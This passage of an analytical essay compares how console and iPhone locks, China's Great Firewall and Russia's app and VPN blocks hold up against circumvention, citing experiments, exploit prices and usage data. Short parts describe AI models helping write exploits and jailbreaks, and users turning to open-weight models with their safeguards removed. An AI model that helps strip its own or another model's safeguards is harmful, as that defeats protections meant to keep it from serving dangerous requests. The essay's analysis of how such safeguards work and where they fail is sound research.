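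In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen, who gave that talk, showed that he had broken the console's start-up program and could run unapproved software at every level of the system. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, relayed Gaasedelen's conclusion that Microsoft cannot repair the flaw. But it affects only the 2013 model, and Pure Xbox (2026) reported that the attack was very difficult and required several hardware changes. Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, pointed out that Microsoft had added protection against physical attacks to the later Xbox One X. Tyson, of Tom's Hardware, thought someone could now build an add-on chip to automate the attack, but added that most of the console's games are available in better quality on PCs. The lock therefore failed only after Microsoft had made nearly all the sales it was meant to protect.

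Good engineering may not be the only reason the Xbox One's security lasted. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode for a small fee, much as Steil had recommended, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the console. The PlayStation 4 also outsold the Xbox One by two to one, which made the Xbox One a less attractive target for pirates. Nobody can say how long the same design would have lasted on a more popular console with no developer mode.

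### The decline of iPhone jailbreaking

Hackers jailbroke the iPhone within weeks of its release in 2007. Early iPhones worked only with selected carriers and lacked many functions, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, so ordinary owners had good reasons to want more control. In February 2013, owners installed a free jailbreak called evasi0n on nearly 7 million devices in four days, about 1.4% of the 500 million iOS devices Apple had sold by then. The percentage was higher among devices still in use, and more owners installed it later, but they remained a small minority.

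Apple kept adding barriers inside the system, so an attacker who once needed one or two flaws came to need a whole series. According to iVerify, which sells phone protection, this complexity moved the work from public jailbreakers to commercial firms that keep their methods secret. Vice reported that the public jailbreak of August 2019 was the first in years for up-to-date iPhones, and it was possible only because Apple had accidentally brought back a flaw it had fixed. Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction tools to the police, later wrote that no reliable jailbreak was left for current versions and that scammers were selling fake ones.

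iOS 26, the version Apple released in September 2025, went 326 days without a public jailbreak, as TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* reported. The one that appeared in August 2026 worked only on a handful of older iPhones. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asked who still needed it, given that European Union rules had already made Apple open up the iPhone somewhat. Apple had also built in many features that people once jailbroke their phones to get. The benefit of breaking the lock had fallen while the cost rose.

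Some iPhone flaws cannot be patched. *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (Belic, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Paradigm Shift, a Barcelona company that sells hacking tools to governments, published one in the start-up code of iPhones from 2018 and 2019, including the XR and the 11. Newer phones were unaffected. Apple can fix other flaws increasingly quickly. Calif's *Reverse engineering Apple's silent security fixes* explains that Apple has been able to install some security fixes silently since iOS 26.1. *Jailbreak iOS 27* (Martin, 2026) relays a developer's report that Apple closed one flaw that looked promising for jailbreaking from its own servers.

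### What an attack costs, and who can pay

Brokers who buy undisclosed flaws and resell them to governments publish price lists, which give a rough measure of the cost of circumvention. Zerodium offered $1 million in 2015 for a remote jailbreak of iOS 9, and $2 million in 2019 for one that required no action by the phone's owner. Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for attacks on iPhones in 2024. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertised up to $20 million in 2023. Apple also pays researchers who report flaws to it. Its top reward was $200,000 when the programme began in 2016 and $1 million from 2019. In October 2025 it announced a top reward of $2 million, which bonuses can raise above $5 million.

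These figures overstate what it costs to jailbreak one's own phone, because they are advertised maximums for attacks on a stranger's phone. An owner who holds the device and knows its passcode has an easier task. Prices also depend on supply. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying some kinds of iPhone attack for a few months because too many people were offering them. Still, someone who discovers an attack worth millions to a broker has a strong reason not to give it away.

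Spyware firms can afford such prices because they spread them over many customers. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that NSO Group, an Israeli company, charged governments $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. Police forces also buy access. An iPhone that stays locked for 72 hours restarts itself, which makes its contents harder to extract. Magnet Forensics, which sells the GrayKey unlocking tool, says it can keep seized phones unlockable beyond that limit (MacDailyNews, *GrayKey maker claims tools can hold seized iPhones in unlockable state*, 2026). Apple's lock therefore stops teenagers who want free games much more reliably than it stops governments that want a journalist's messages.

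Expensive attacks can spread beyond the people who paid for them. The Google threat analysis *The Proliferation of DarkSword* described a set of iPhone flaws that several spyware vendors and suspected state hackers had used since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. In *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki argued that leaked attack kits and AI are ending the period when such attacks were rare and costly. They wrote for iVerify, which profits from concern about iPhone security, but other evidence from 2026 also supports their argument.

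The clearest example comes from Calif, a security company. In May it used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to write an attack on a Mac within five days, defeating protections in Apple's M5 chip. In October it jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, again with help from AI. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) noted that this was the first jailbreak of current Apple hardware since iOS 9 to survive a restart. Martin's *Le jailbreak de Calif contourne le mode isolement d'iOS 27* (2026) reported that in November Calif defeated Lockdown Mode, Apple's strictest setting for people at risk from spyware, on the same phone.

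None of this gave the public a jailbreak. Calif said it would not release its October tool and was reporting the flaws to Apple, which had closed most of them in iOS 27.2, according to MacTechNews. Reporting a flaw before publishing it is a social norm among security researchers. Bounties reinforce the norm, but researchers may ignore it when they are not paid. *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) described a hacker who reported two PlayStation 5 flaws, learned that someone else had already reported them and that he would get nothing, and then announced a public release.

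### Bans, prosecutions and legal jailbreaks

Nintendo has relied on enforcement more than most, partly because its first Switch console had a permanent flaw. Researchers published the flaw in April 2018, when Nintendo had sold more than 14 million consoles. The company changed the chip in new consoles but could not fix those it had sold, so it pursued people who sold tools for playing pirated games. American prosecutors charged three members of Team Xecuter, a group that sold such devices and software. Gary Bowser, a Canadian, pleaded guilty and in February 2022 was sentenced to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay $4.5 million in restitution and $10 million to settle Nintendo's suit. Neither of the other two had faced trial by then.

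In 2024 the developers of Yuzu, a program that ran Switch games on other computers, agreed to pay Nintendo $2.4 million and shut Yuzu down. Other programmers republished its open-source code within days. As with DVD copying, the law had the most effect on people who ran a business and could be identified and found.

Online bans reach ordinary owners more easily than court cases do. In 2009 Microsoft cut off modified Xbox 360s from its online service, perhaps as many as a million according to press estimates. In 2025 Nintendo began banning Switch 2 consoles on which it detected cartridges made for copied games. A ban is mild compared with prison, but it is quick and likely, because the console sends data to the company that imposes the ban. Nagin's review suggests that this kind of punishment should work best. Bans also affect innocent people, including some who bought second-hand consoles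 that Nintendo had already banned.

Players can avoid a ban by staying offline and refusing updates, as Parreno advised anyone planning to jailbreak a PlayStation 5 to do. But they then lose online play and may be unable to run new games. In *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here*, Harper (2026) told readers to think twice about jailbreaking if they wanted to play *Grand Theft Auto 6*.

American law treats phones differently from consoles. In July 2010 the Librarian of Congress exempted phone jailbreaking from the ban on circumvention, over Apple's objections, provided that owners did it to run lawfully obtained software. In 2012 the Librarian renewed the exemption but refused a similar one for consoles, where jailbreaking was more closely linked to piracy. Tablets gained an exemption in 2015. Apple did not have to help, and it could still fix the flaws that jailbreaks used. Phone jailbreaking declined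 over the following decade even though it had become legal. The lock and falling demand evidently limited it far more than the threat of punishment did.

### Does every device get hacked?

Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, argued that protection for games always fails eventually if an attacker can handle the device. Prado, in *Breaking the console*, found the same cycle of protection, study and defeat repeated over decades. It is hard to dispute that protection eventually fails, but the time this takes and the number of devices affected vary greatly.

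| Device or system | Released | Public defeat | Time it held | What the defeat covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Xbox | November 2001 | Mid-2002 | About half a year | Early consoles; later versions also fell |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Consoles made before Nintendo changed the chip |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | By 2016 | Two to three years | Consoles with older system software |
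| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | The 2013 model only |
| iOS 26 | September 2025 | August 2026 | 326 days | A handful of older iPhones |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 (reported) | 16 months | Limitations remain |

The jailbreaking of the PlayStation 5 is harder to date. Sony released the console in November 2020, and jailbreaks for old versions of its software appeared from 2022. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* covered a much broader one in September 2026. Three weeks later, according to Campbell (2026) in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, a video appeared to show that hackers had broken the newest version too. Owners were soon posting about pirating thousands of games. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, still judged that the vast majority of players lack the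 time and attention span to jailbreak a console. He gave no figures, but the example of evasi0n supports him, since it reached only a small share of devices even though it was unusually easy to install.

Stopping most owners is good enough for a console maker, but it is little comfort to someone whose phone a government wants to read.

The locks that held longest had several advantages. The manufacturer designed the main chip and trusted nothing outside it. After a break, it could replace all the software not built into the chip and stop owners from reinstalling older versions. Most owners wanted the online service or the latest updates, and lawful alternatives such as developer mode gave some would-be attackers what they wanted. On the Xbox One, even a successful attack required soldering on each console. Protected films lack nearly all these advantages.

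AI reduces R, the cost of finding a way in, but does much less to reduce m when every machine needs physical work. The reported Switch 2 jailbreak was made with help from OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, though *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) stressed that it was not a one-click hack. AI most threatens locks that software alone can break, because m is close to zero once somebody publishes the tool. The manufacturer then has to find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them, and PhoneArena reported that Apple has begun sending out security updates earlier for this reason.

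## Internet censorship in China

The Chinese government tries to control what more than a billion people read online. Unlike the customers of a console maker, which controls the programs that run on its machines, these people use phones and computers made by many companies. The government therefore places most of its controls in the network and in the businesses that run websites and apps. Ways around these controls have existed for as long as the controls have, but most people do not use them.

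### The Great Firewall and the law on VPNs

The Great Firewall blocks foreign websites for people in mainland China. It has operated since 2003 as part of a Ministry of Public Security programme. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, reported that it blocked nine of the 20 leading news sites and 12 of the world's 100 most visited websites, including Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

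The firewall inspects traffic between Chinese and foreign networks. When a computer looks up the address of a banned site, the firewall can return a false one. It can also discard traffic to particular addresses or cut a connection. A VPN hides the user's real destination, so the firewall looks for traffic patterns typical of VPNs and blocks those connections too.

The Chinese state relies on companies to censor the internet within China. The law places duties on domestic platforms and internet providers (IANS, *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students*, 2026). Social networks such as Weibo and WeChat filter keywords and delete posts, and news outlets censor themselves because a forbidden story could ruin them. Online content passes through these companies, and the government can punish them far more easily than it can punish their users.

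For a long time the government left VPN users alone. In 2015 no Chinese law dealt explicitly with using a VPN, and more than a dozen circumvention tools were available, ranging from free to $25 a month. The government could evidently disrupt these tools, because it cut off some services every March during parliament's annual session. Chen and Yang presumed that it tolerated them for the rest of the year because businesses needed them.

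In 2017 the Chinese government began a crackdown on VPN suppliers. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese App Store that summer, and in December a court in Guangxi sentenced a VPN seller, Wu Xiangyang, to five and a half years in prison. Police have also fined some individual users under a regulation from the 1990s that requires international connections to use approved channels. State-approved VPNs still exist, but they block many foreign sites and the authorities monitor them heavily, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

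### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argued that the gaps in this system help the government. She distinguished three methods of censorship. Fear is the threat of punishment for spreading or reading something. Friction makes information take more time or money to reach. Flooding means publishing so much other material that it distracts or confuses people.

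Roberts compared friction and flooding to a tax. In an interview with the Asia Experts Forum, *Molly Roberts on Censored*, she explained that people can still get information they really want, but most are discouraged from looking. A harsher policy could provoke the public and deprive the government of information about what people think. Friction is also hard to notice, because someone who gives up on a slow page may blame the connection. The government directs fear mainly at journalists and opinion leaders, whom a small delay would not stop.

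In the compliance condition, friction adds only a little to c, the cost of circumvention, but that is enough if b, the benefit of reading the banned material, is even smaller. Roberts's survey evidence suggests this is true for most people. According to China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*, she found that only 30% of internet users knew the firewall existed and 5% had ever got past it. She and William Hobbs also estimated that people in Hong Kong, where the firewall does not apply, were about 65 times as likely to post on Twitter on a given day as internet users on the mainland.

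### An experiment with Beijing students

These figures do not show whether people stay behind the firewall because they lack the money or skill to get past it, fear punishment, or have no interest in the sites it blocks. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this by giving students free access to those sites.

Accounts of the experiment give different sizes because they count students at different stages. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary, gives about 1,400 students, while the paper's introduction gives 1,800. In November 2015, 1,807 students at two Beijing universities completed the first survey. The researchers continued to survey the 331 who already used circumvention tools, but randomly assigned only the other 1,476. The paper's main sample is the 1,372 of the original 1,807 who completed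 the final survey in April 2017.

The researchers gave two thirds of the 1,476 students a free 18-month subscription to a fast circumvention tool that took less than a minute to set up. They separately chose two thirds of the students to encourage to read foreign news for four months. For the first two months, these students received newsletters about blocked news sites. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding answers through the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. The tool recorded which foreign sites its users visited, and the students knew this.

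Of the students who received access alone, only 53% activated the tool, despite six reminders. Missed messages probably don't explain the low rate, because 86% of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Active users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

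The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters had little effect. While the payments lasted, encouraged students spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. Over the next 14 months, with no payments, those who had activated the tool still spent 4.4 more minutes a week there than students with access alone. They read more when the site carried stories that Chinese media had suppressed. In the week the Panama Papers appeared, for example, their reading time was 157% above its average.

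| Outcome | Access alone | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the tool | 53% | 68% |
| Median weekly time on the *New York Times* site, among those who activated the tool | 0.4 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Paid to renew after 18 months | 21% | 23% |

Fewer than 1% of students who had received no access bought a subscription when the researchers offered one at the end. The other two groups renewed at similar rates, which suggests that many people pay for a VPN for reasons other than news. Students given only access read almost no foreign news, so those who renewed presumably wanted search, social media or entertainment.

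Reading foreign news changed what the encouraged students believed. On a quiz about seven censored events, they gave an average of 0.9 more correct answers than the other students. They predicted Chinese economic growth of 5.9%, about 0.9 percentage points lower than the others, and their trust in the central government was 21% lower. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate study abroad, but no more likely to report joining protests. Their new beliefs were not always more accurate. For instance, their forecasts for the Shanghai stock index were slightly worse than the other students'.

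### Why demand was low

Chen and Yang concluded that fear did not explain the students' lack of interest. When asked directly, 69% of students said they did not completely trust the central government, and a survey method that concealed individual answers gave almost the same figure, 70%. Most students who used the tool also visited pornographic sites at least once, although they knew that it logged their browsing. The students had probably underestimated the value of foreign news. Before the experiment, those without circumvention tools thought it would add little to domestic news. The encouraged students changed their minds after reading it.

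Yang pointed out in *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019) that growing up with a blocked internet could have kept these students' demand for foreign information low. The compliance condition treats b and c as separate, but here years of a high c probably reduced b. State campaigns against Western media may have reduced b further. Removing the technical barrier therefore did not undo the effects of censorship.

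Information also spread slowly among students. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's model, censorship could survive even if many more students received free access. It would be much more fragile if they were all encouraged to read foreign news as well, because enough of them would then read it and pass it on to inform the rest.

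The results need careful interpretation because most participants attended one of China's top universities and the experiment took place when users faced little risk of punishment. Random assignment also excluded students who had already bypassed the firewall, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the people most motivated to do so.

### The Instagram block of 2014

Low demand for blocked sites keeps people from evading the firewall only while the government blocks things they do not miss. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, it suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland used for photographs and celebrity news. Hobbs and Roberts tracked the response through posts geotagged in China, app rankings and visits to blocked Wikipedia pages.

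The block reduced Instagram use by almost half, but the 53% of users who stayed had to get past the firewall. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimated very roughly that between 8 million and 16 million people evaded the firewall to keep using Instagram.

Once they had a VPN, they could reach everything else the government had blocked. New Twitter registrations from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Nearly 80% of the accounts the new users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but within days some of these users were discussing the Hong Kong protests. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including those of pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts called this a gateway effect, because people obtained a tool for one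 purpose and then used it for others.

They expected a block to increase censorship circumvention when it is sudden, the service has no good substitute and users are unlikely to be punished. These conditions are also relevant to Russia's blocking of messaging apps. China had treated Google more cautiously, slowing its services for years before blocking them completely. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* that a crisis can have the same effect as a sudden block.

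The study fits the Beijing experiment better than it first seems to. Like the students, the Instagram users did not seek out political news. They had lost something they used every day, so b was suddenly large for them. The government seems to have noticed the rise in circumvention. VPN users reported growing difficulties from November 2014, and the authorities upgraded the firewall in January 2015, although nobody outside the government knows whether the Instagram episode was the reason.

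### The firewall in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent evidence comes from a September 2025 leak of more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from Geedge Networks, a company that builds censorship equipment, and a research laboratory that works with it. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the Great Firewall's history. According to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*, Geedge built separate provincial systems in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian that can identify and block VPNs. It also supplied equipment to Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia.

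*Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) used leaked data to study VPN use. VPNs carried 4% of outbound internet traffic in Xinjiang, compared with 29% in Western countries (Hashim, 2026, *China Steps Up Crackdown on Unauthorised VPN Use, Report*). Traffic data is better evidence than a survey in which people must admit to breaking a rule, but it does not show how many people use VPNs. Xinjiang is also under exceptionally close surveillance, so the figure cannot be generalized to the whole country.

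National estimates are less reliable. ChinaFile's *IV. Evading the Locknet* cites estimates that about 30% of internet users had circumvention tools in 2015 and 2018, but only about 3% in 2022. It warns that many such estimates rest on small samples or unexplained methods. The 30% figure may always have been too high, since Roberts's figure is 5% and Chen and Yang cite a 2012 report by US congressional researchers that estimated 1% to 8% regularly bought such tools. According to Mysterium VPN, which sells a competing product, the circumvention service Lantern fell from more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 to fewer than half a million two years later. This suggests a recent fall in circumvention, though some of those users may have moved to other services.

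Another crackdown began in April 2026. Chinascope's *Documents on China’s Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use*, which draws on leaked and reported documents, described it as more coordinated across departments than earlier ones. Since September, universities, hospitals and government offices have also targeted individual users. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026), a timeline compiled from posts on X, records university notices that call all VPN use illegal, whatever the purpose. These notices are the institutions' own statements and are not based on any new statute.

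The threatened penalties for students who use VPNs include losing scholarships, places on postgraduate courses and civil-service jobs. One college in Zhejiang awarded a 170,000-yuan contract for a system that searches cross-border browsing by account and builds profiles of users. A notice from a finance university told students not to install VPNs even if they could not find the academic literature they needed. One student reported being called in for questioning after visiting the websites of the Australian and New Zealand immigration authorities without using a VPN.

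China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) inferred from tender documents of this kind that the emphasis is shifting from blocking people to identifying and punishing them. In Roberts's terms, this shift extends fear from journalists to ordinary students. It also raises p, the chance of punishment, because a university that knows the name behind each account can catch a large proportion of the people using its network. Nagin's research suggests that this should deter more people than a few long prison sentences, but Roberts's work suggests that it will also make the censorship harder to ignore.

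### How far the comparison with AI goes

Most AI users will probably behave like most of the Beijing students. If a hosted model refuses a request, few will look for an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, even if one is free. A safeguard that a skilled person can defeat may therefore still determine what most people do. But the Instagram case suggests that if a government suddenly withdrew a popular AI service, many ordinary users might move to less restricted models and discover what else those models will do.

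The comparison fails for harms that a few people can cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A safeguard against those harms has to stop determined users, and Chen and Yang's experiment excluded their closest equivalent, the students who had already found a way around the censorship. Circumvention also spreads differently, since a student who read about a censored event passed on only part of what she knew to her roommate, whereas anyone who downloads an altered model gets the complete model.

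## Russia's blocking of messaging apps and VPNs

Unlike the students in Chen and Yang's study, who had grown up without the blocked sites and mostly did not miss them, Russians had used WhatsApp, Telegram and YouTube freely for years before their government restricted them. Tens of millions opened Telegram every day to talk to relatives, read the news or deal with customers. The Russian case therefore shows how well enforcement works against established habits.

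### The VPN law, the failed block and the state filters

Russia's first law on VPNs took effect on 1 November 2017. It required VPN providers to keep their Russian users away from banned sites but did not ban VPNs themselves, as Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) explains. If a provider refused, internet operators had to block its service on the orders of Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. In March 2018 Roskomnadzor also forbade operators to use the page shown in place of a blocked site to mention ways around the block.

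In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered operators to block Telegram, which had refused to give the Federal Security Service (FSB) the means to read users' messages. At the time, operators blocked services mainly by refusing traffic to their internet addresses. Telegram moved to addresses rented from Amazon and Google, and Roskomnadzor blocked more than 15 million of these. Many belonged to unrelated businesses, while Telegram kept working for most people. Roskomnadzor formally gave up in June 2020. According to *The Great Russian Firewall*, a report by the Warsaw research institute OSW, the failure made Telegram a symbol of resistance.

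Russia's "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, made every operator install state filtering equipment known by its Russian initials, TSPU. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls this equipment centrally, so it no longer relies on each operator to carry out a block. The filters can also recognise some services by their traffic patterns, which lets Roskomnadzor slow one service without cutting off others at nearby addresses.

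Roskomnadzor began slowing YouTube on computers and televisions in September 2024 and on phones in December. OSW reported that by February 2025 YouTube's traffic in Russia had fallen by 80%, but the number of Russian users had fallen only from 96 million to a little under 90 million. People evidently kept using YouTube but watched much less, and some of the missing traffic had probably moved to VPNs, where Roskomnadzor's filters could not identify it. The government never formally banned YouTube. It expected viewers frustrated by the slow service to move to Russian video sites.

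### From blocked calls to blocked apps

Roskomnadzor blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, citing fraud, but Russia's central bank attributed nearly half of fraud cases to ordinary calls and text messages and only 16% to messaging apps. In the autumn operators began blocking new account registrations, and in late October the regulator confirmed that it was restricting both services. It tightened the limits on WhatsApp over the winter and on Telegram from February 2026. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) reports that Telegram's availability to people without a VPN fell to 5% in the first ten days of April. By June neither app worked without a VPN.

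The government wanted people to move to Max, a messaging app owned by the Russian technology company VK. Kremlin critics warn that the security services could use Max to track people, which VK denies. The Insider's *Only a fraction of Russia’s public-sector Telegram audience had moved to Max* reports that even official channels had gained few followers there by 1 April, the planned date of the Telegram block.

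In mid-April the authorities also enlisted more than 20 Russian websites, including the state services portal, Sberbank and the online shops Ozon and Wildberries, which began to block visitors who had a VPN switched on. Someone who uses a VPN to read WhatsApp messages now has to switch it off to buy a train ticket and switch it on again afterwards. This makes getting around the blocks a daily inconvenience, and the state does not have to identify or punish anyone.

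### How far usage fell

The most widely quoted measurements come from Rodnaya Rech, a Russian media group, and cover January to May 2026. The newspaper Kommersant published them on 22 June in *Медиапотребительское отношение*. *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026) reports that WhatsApp's daily reach, the number of people who use it on an average day, fell by 43% to 25.6 million. Telegram's fell by 49.3% to 40.2 million, while Max's rose by 36.6% to 68.6 million. *Russians spend less time online* (www1.ru, 2026) repeats the same group's numbers, so it is not independent confirmation.

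Calculating back from the later figures gives about 79 million daily users for Telegram in January and about 45 million for WhatsApp. Telegram therefore lost roughly 39 million and WhatsApp 19 million, while Max gained 18 million. Many people used more than one app, so these changes do not show how many switched, but they suggest that much of Telegram's loss was not matched by new daily users of Max.

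Other measurements give different impressions, largely because they count different things.

| Measure | Telegram | WhatsApp | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reach in May 2026 (Rodnaya Rech) | 40.2 million, down 49% since January | 25.6 million, down 43% since January | 68.6 million, up 37% since January |
| Monthly audience in June 2026 (Mediascope) | 75.7 million | – | 86.2 million |
| Daily reach in August 2026 (Mediascope) | 33.8 million, down 33% since April | 22.6 million, down 24% since April | – |
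| Monthly Android audience in September 2026 (Digital Budget) | 114 million, up 26% in a year | 57.9 million, down 30% in a year | – |

Meduza's *Foreign messaging app audience in Russia* (2026) took its June figures from Mediascope, a company that measures media audiences. A monthly audience includes anyone who opened the app at least once that month, so it can stay large even when daily use falls sharply. Antipov made this point in October when he compared Mediascope's August figures with those of the consultancy Digital Budget.

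Digital Budget's reported growth for Telegram should still be treated with caution, because its total for Android phones alone is about 50% higher than Mediascope's June audience. Kommersant's *Новый app развития* (2026) noted that Mediascope's reach figures had disappeared from its website by early October, which makes checking harder. The same article reported that WhatsApp's monthly Android audience rose 1.7% in July and 4.4% in August, then fell 0.5% in September. Analysts took the figures as a sign that people had found ways around the block and returned to their usual contacts.

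Growth in the use of services that Russia blocked years ago supports that explanation. Instagram, Discord and Threads all gained daily users between January and May 2026, according to Kommersant's *Аудитория заблокированных в России соцсетей выросла* (2026). Perhaps people who installed a VPN for Telegram found that it also opened Instagram, as Chinese users discovered Twitter after China blocked Instagram in 2014. If so, the fall in use during the first months after a block overstates the block's lasting effect.

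Messaging apps are vulnerable to blocking in a way that films are not, because a messenger is useful only if the people one wants to reach are on it, while a film plays just as well if nobody else has a copy. If half the users leave at random, only a quarter of the original pairs of contacts can still talk there, because both people have to stay. In practice, families and groups of friends tend to move together, which softens the effect. But each departure makes the app less useful to someone who remains, so a block can empty an app without directly stopping every user. Telegram's public channels are less affected, since a reader needs only the publisher to stay.

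### VPNs and the second phone

Demand for VPNs rose as the messaging apps stopped working. In March 2026 people downloaded the five most popular VPN apps 9.2 million times from Google's store, 14 times as often as a year earlier, according to Digital Budget figures in The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report. Downloads overstate the number of users, because people whose VPN stops working install another. Five leading VPN apps had 35.7 million downloads between March 2025 and March 2026, but the research firm Sensor Tower put the active audience of the top five at 7.3 million at the end of 2025.

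Surveys suggest that a large minority of Russians, and perhaps a majority, use VPNs. In April 2026, Russian Field found that 40% of 1,600 respondents used one. In a June survey by the research company MAR Consult, 52% said they used one at least occasionally and 8% said they had stopped. Only about 10% said they would give up VPNs, as CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026) reported. But the restrictions had made using a VPN much harder for 30%, and a third had needed to find and install a new service.

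Russian surveys deserve some distrust. Valery Fedorov, who heads the state-funded pollster VCIOM, said in November that its index of public trust in polls had fallen to 25%, from 34% in 2023. The Moscow Times' Russian service, which reported his remarks, noted that VCIOM finds 58% of Russians in favour of Max and ready to switch to it. Respondents may also hide their VPN use, which would make the true share higher than the surveys suggest. But usage data also suggest that circumvention is widespread. By May, Telegram hardly worked without some form of circumvention, and about 40 million people were using the app every day.

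Many Russians use both the state's messaging app, Max, and foreign ones. A 41-year-old interior designer in Moscow told Reuters that she uses a VPN to reach friends abroad on WhatsApp and keeps a second phone for clients who write to her on Max. Sources close to the Kremlin said that loyal officials also keep a separate phone for Max, and that some remove its camera and microphone. These people count as Max users, but they have hardly accepted the surveillance that critics associate with the app.

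### What the blocks cost

Blocking also harmed people and businesses whose support the government wanted to keep. In a survey by the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, 85% of companies called the effects of internet restrictions critical or significant. When Wildberries began turning away VPN users, its traffic fell by 10%. Soldiers at the front lost a useful way to communicate when Telegram stopped working.

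Some of the damage comes from mobile internet shutdowns rather than blocking. The FSB has ordered these shutdowns repeatedly since 2025, saying that Ukrainian drones can use mobile internet to navigate, and Moscow had an outage of nearly three weeks in March 2026. In an August survey by the independent Levada Center, two thirds of respondents said they had recently had trouble with mobile internet or messengers, and one in five said internet restrictions had made life seriously harder.

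The public disliked the policy but did not stop it. In a Levada poll in March, 55% disapproved of the plan to block Telegram and WhatsApp, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026). Vladimir Putin's approval rating in VCIOM's polls fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April, though rising prices, taxes and war fatigue probably contributed. Mikhail Komin of the Center for European Policy Analysis described unsanctioned protests across the country, followed by searches and arrests of organisers. InternetUA's *Росіяни почали протестувати проти кремля, але не через війну* (2026), which relays his account, adds that the government postponed a charge for heavy use of foreign internet traffic until the autumn and a compulsory register of mobile devices indefinitely. Komin saw the register partly as an attempt to end the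 two-phone habit.

Filtering costs the state relatively little. The budget sets aside about 60 billion rubles over three years, or roughly $720 million at October's exchange rate. That is less than $2 a year for each of the 136 million Russians who are online. Most of the total cost falls on companies and users and does not appear in the budget.

### Faster blocking after the election

The concessions did not last. In the week after the parliamentary election in September, ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). The authorities had already banned Russian hosting companies from serving VPNs that bypass blocks. In October the digital ministry was considering a limit on how much foreign data each person may use on home and mobile connections. VPN traffic goes through servers abroad, so it would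 use up the allowance even for visits to Russian sites. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* notes that the limit could also affect people without a VPN, because many Russian pages load fonts, images or videos from foreign servers. The ministry said it was too early to tell which proposals would become law.

Blocking of VPN servers sped up in November. Antipov (2026), in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки*, summarised an analysis of about 1.3 million messages VPN administrators exchanged over 15 months. One administrator lost 19 server addresses within a minute on 5 November. Another administrator's first server had lasted more than a year, but the latest failed after four days. Many servers came back on 7 November, but the restrictions returned a day later. By mid-November, administrators reported blocks within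 one or two minutes on the networks of the operators MTS and MGTS.

News had emerged that month that developers had finished a 2.27-billion-ruble filtering system based on machine learning, but nobody has shown that it caused the change. The messages come from one professional community, and the analyst made no independent measurements. An outage can also easily look like censorship. Complaints about failures peaked on 15 August, apparently because a cooling system had broken down in a foreign data centre.

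Even precise filters disrupt services they aren't meant to block. In late November a project called Red Atlas found broken connections to foreign servers on part of one mobile network, including some that deliver content for Apple and Microsoft.

### Success and failure in the same figures

The Russian state roughly halved the daily use of two very popular apps in five months, mostly without punishing users. But about 40 million people still opened Telegram every day in May, after the state had blocked hundreds of VPN services. Whether enforcement worked depends on what the government wanted.

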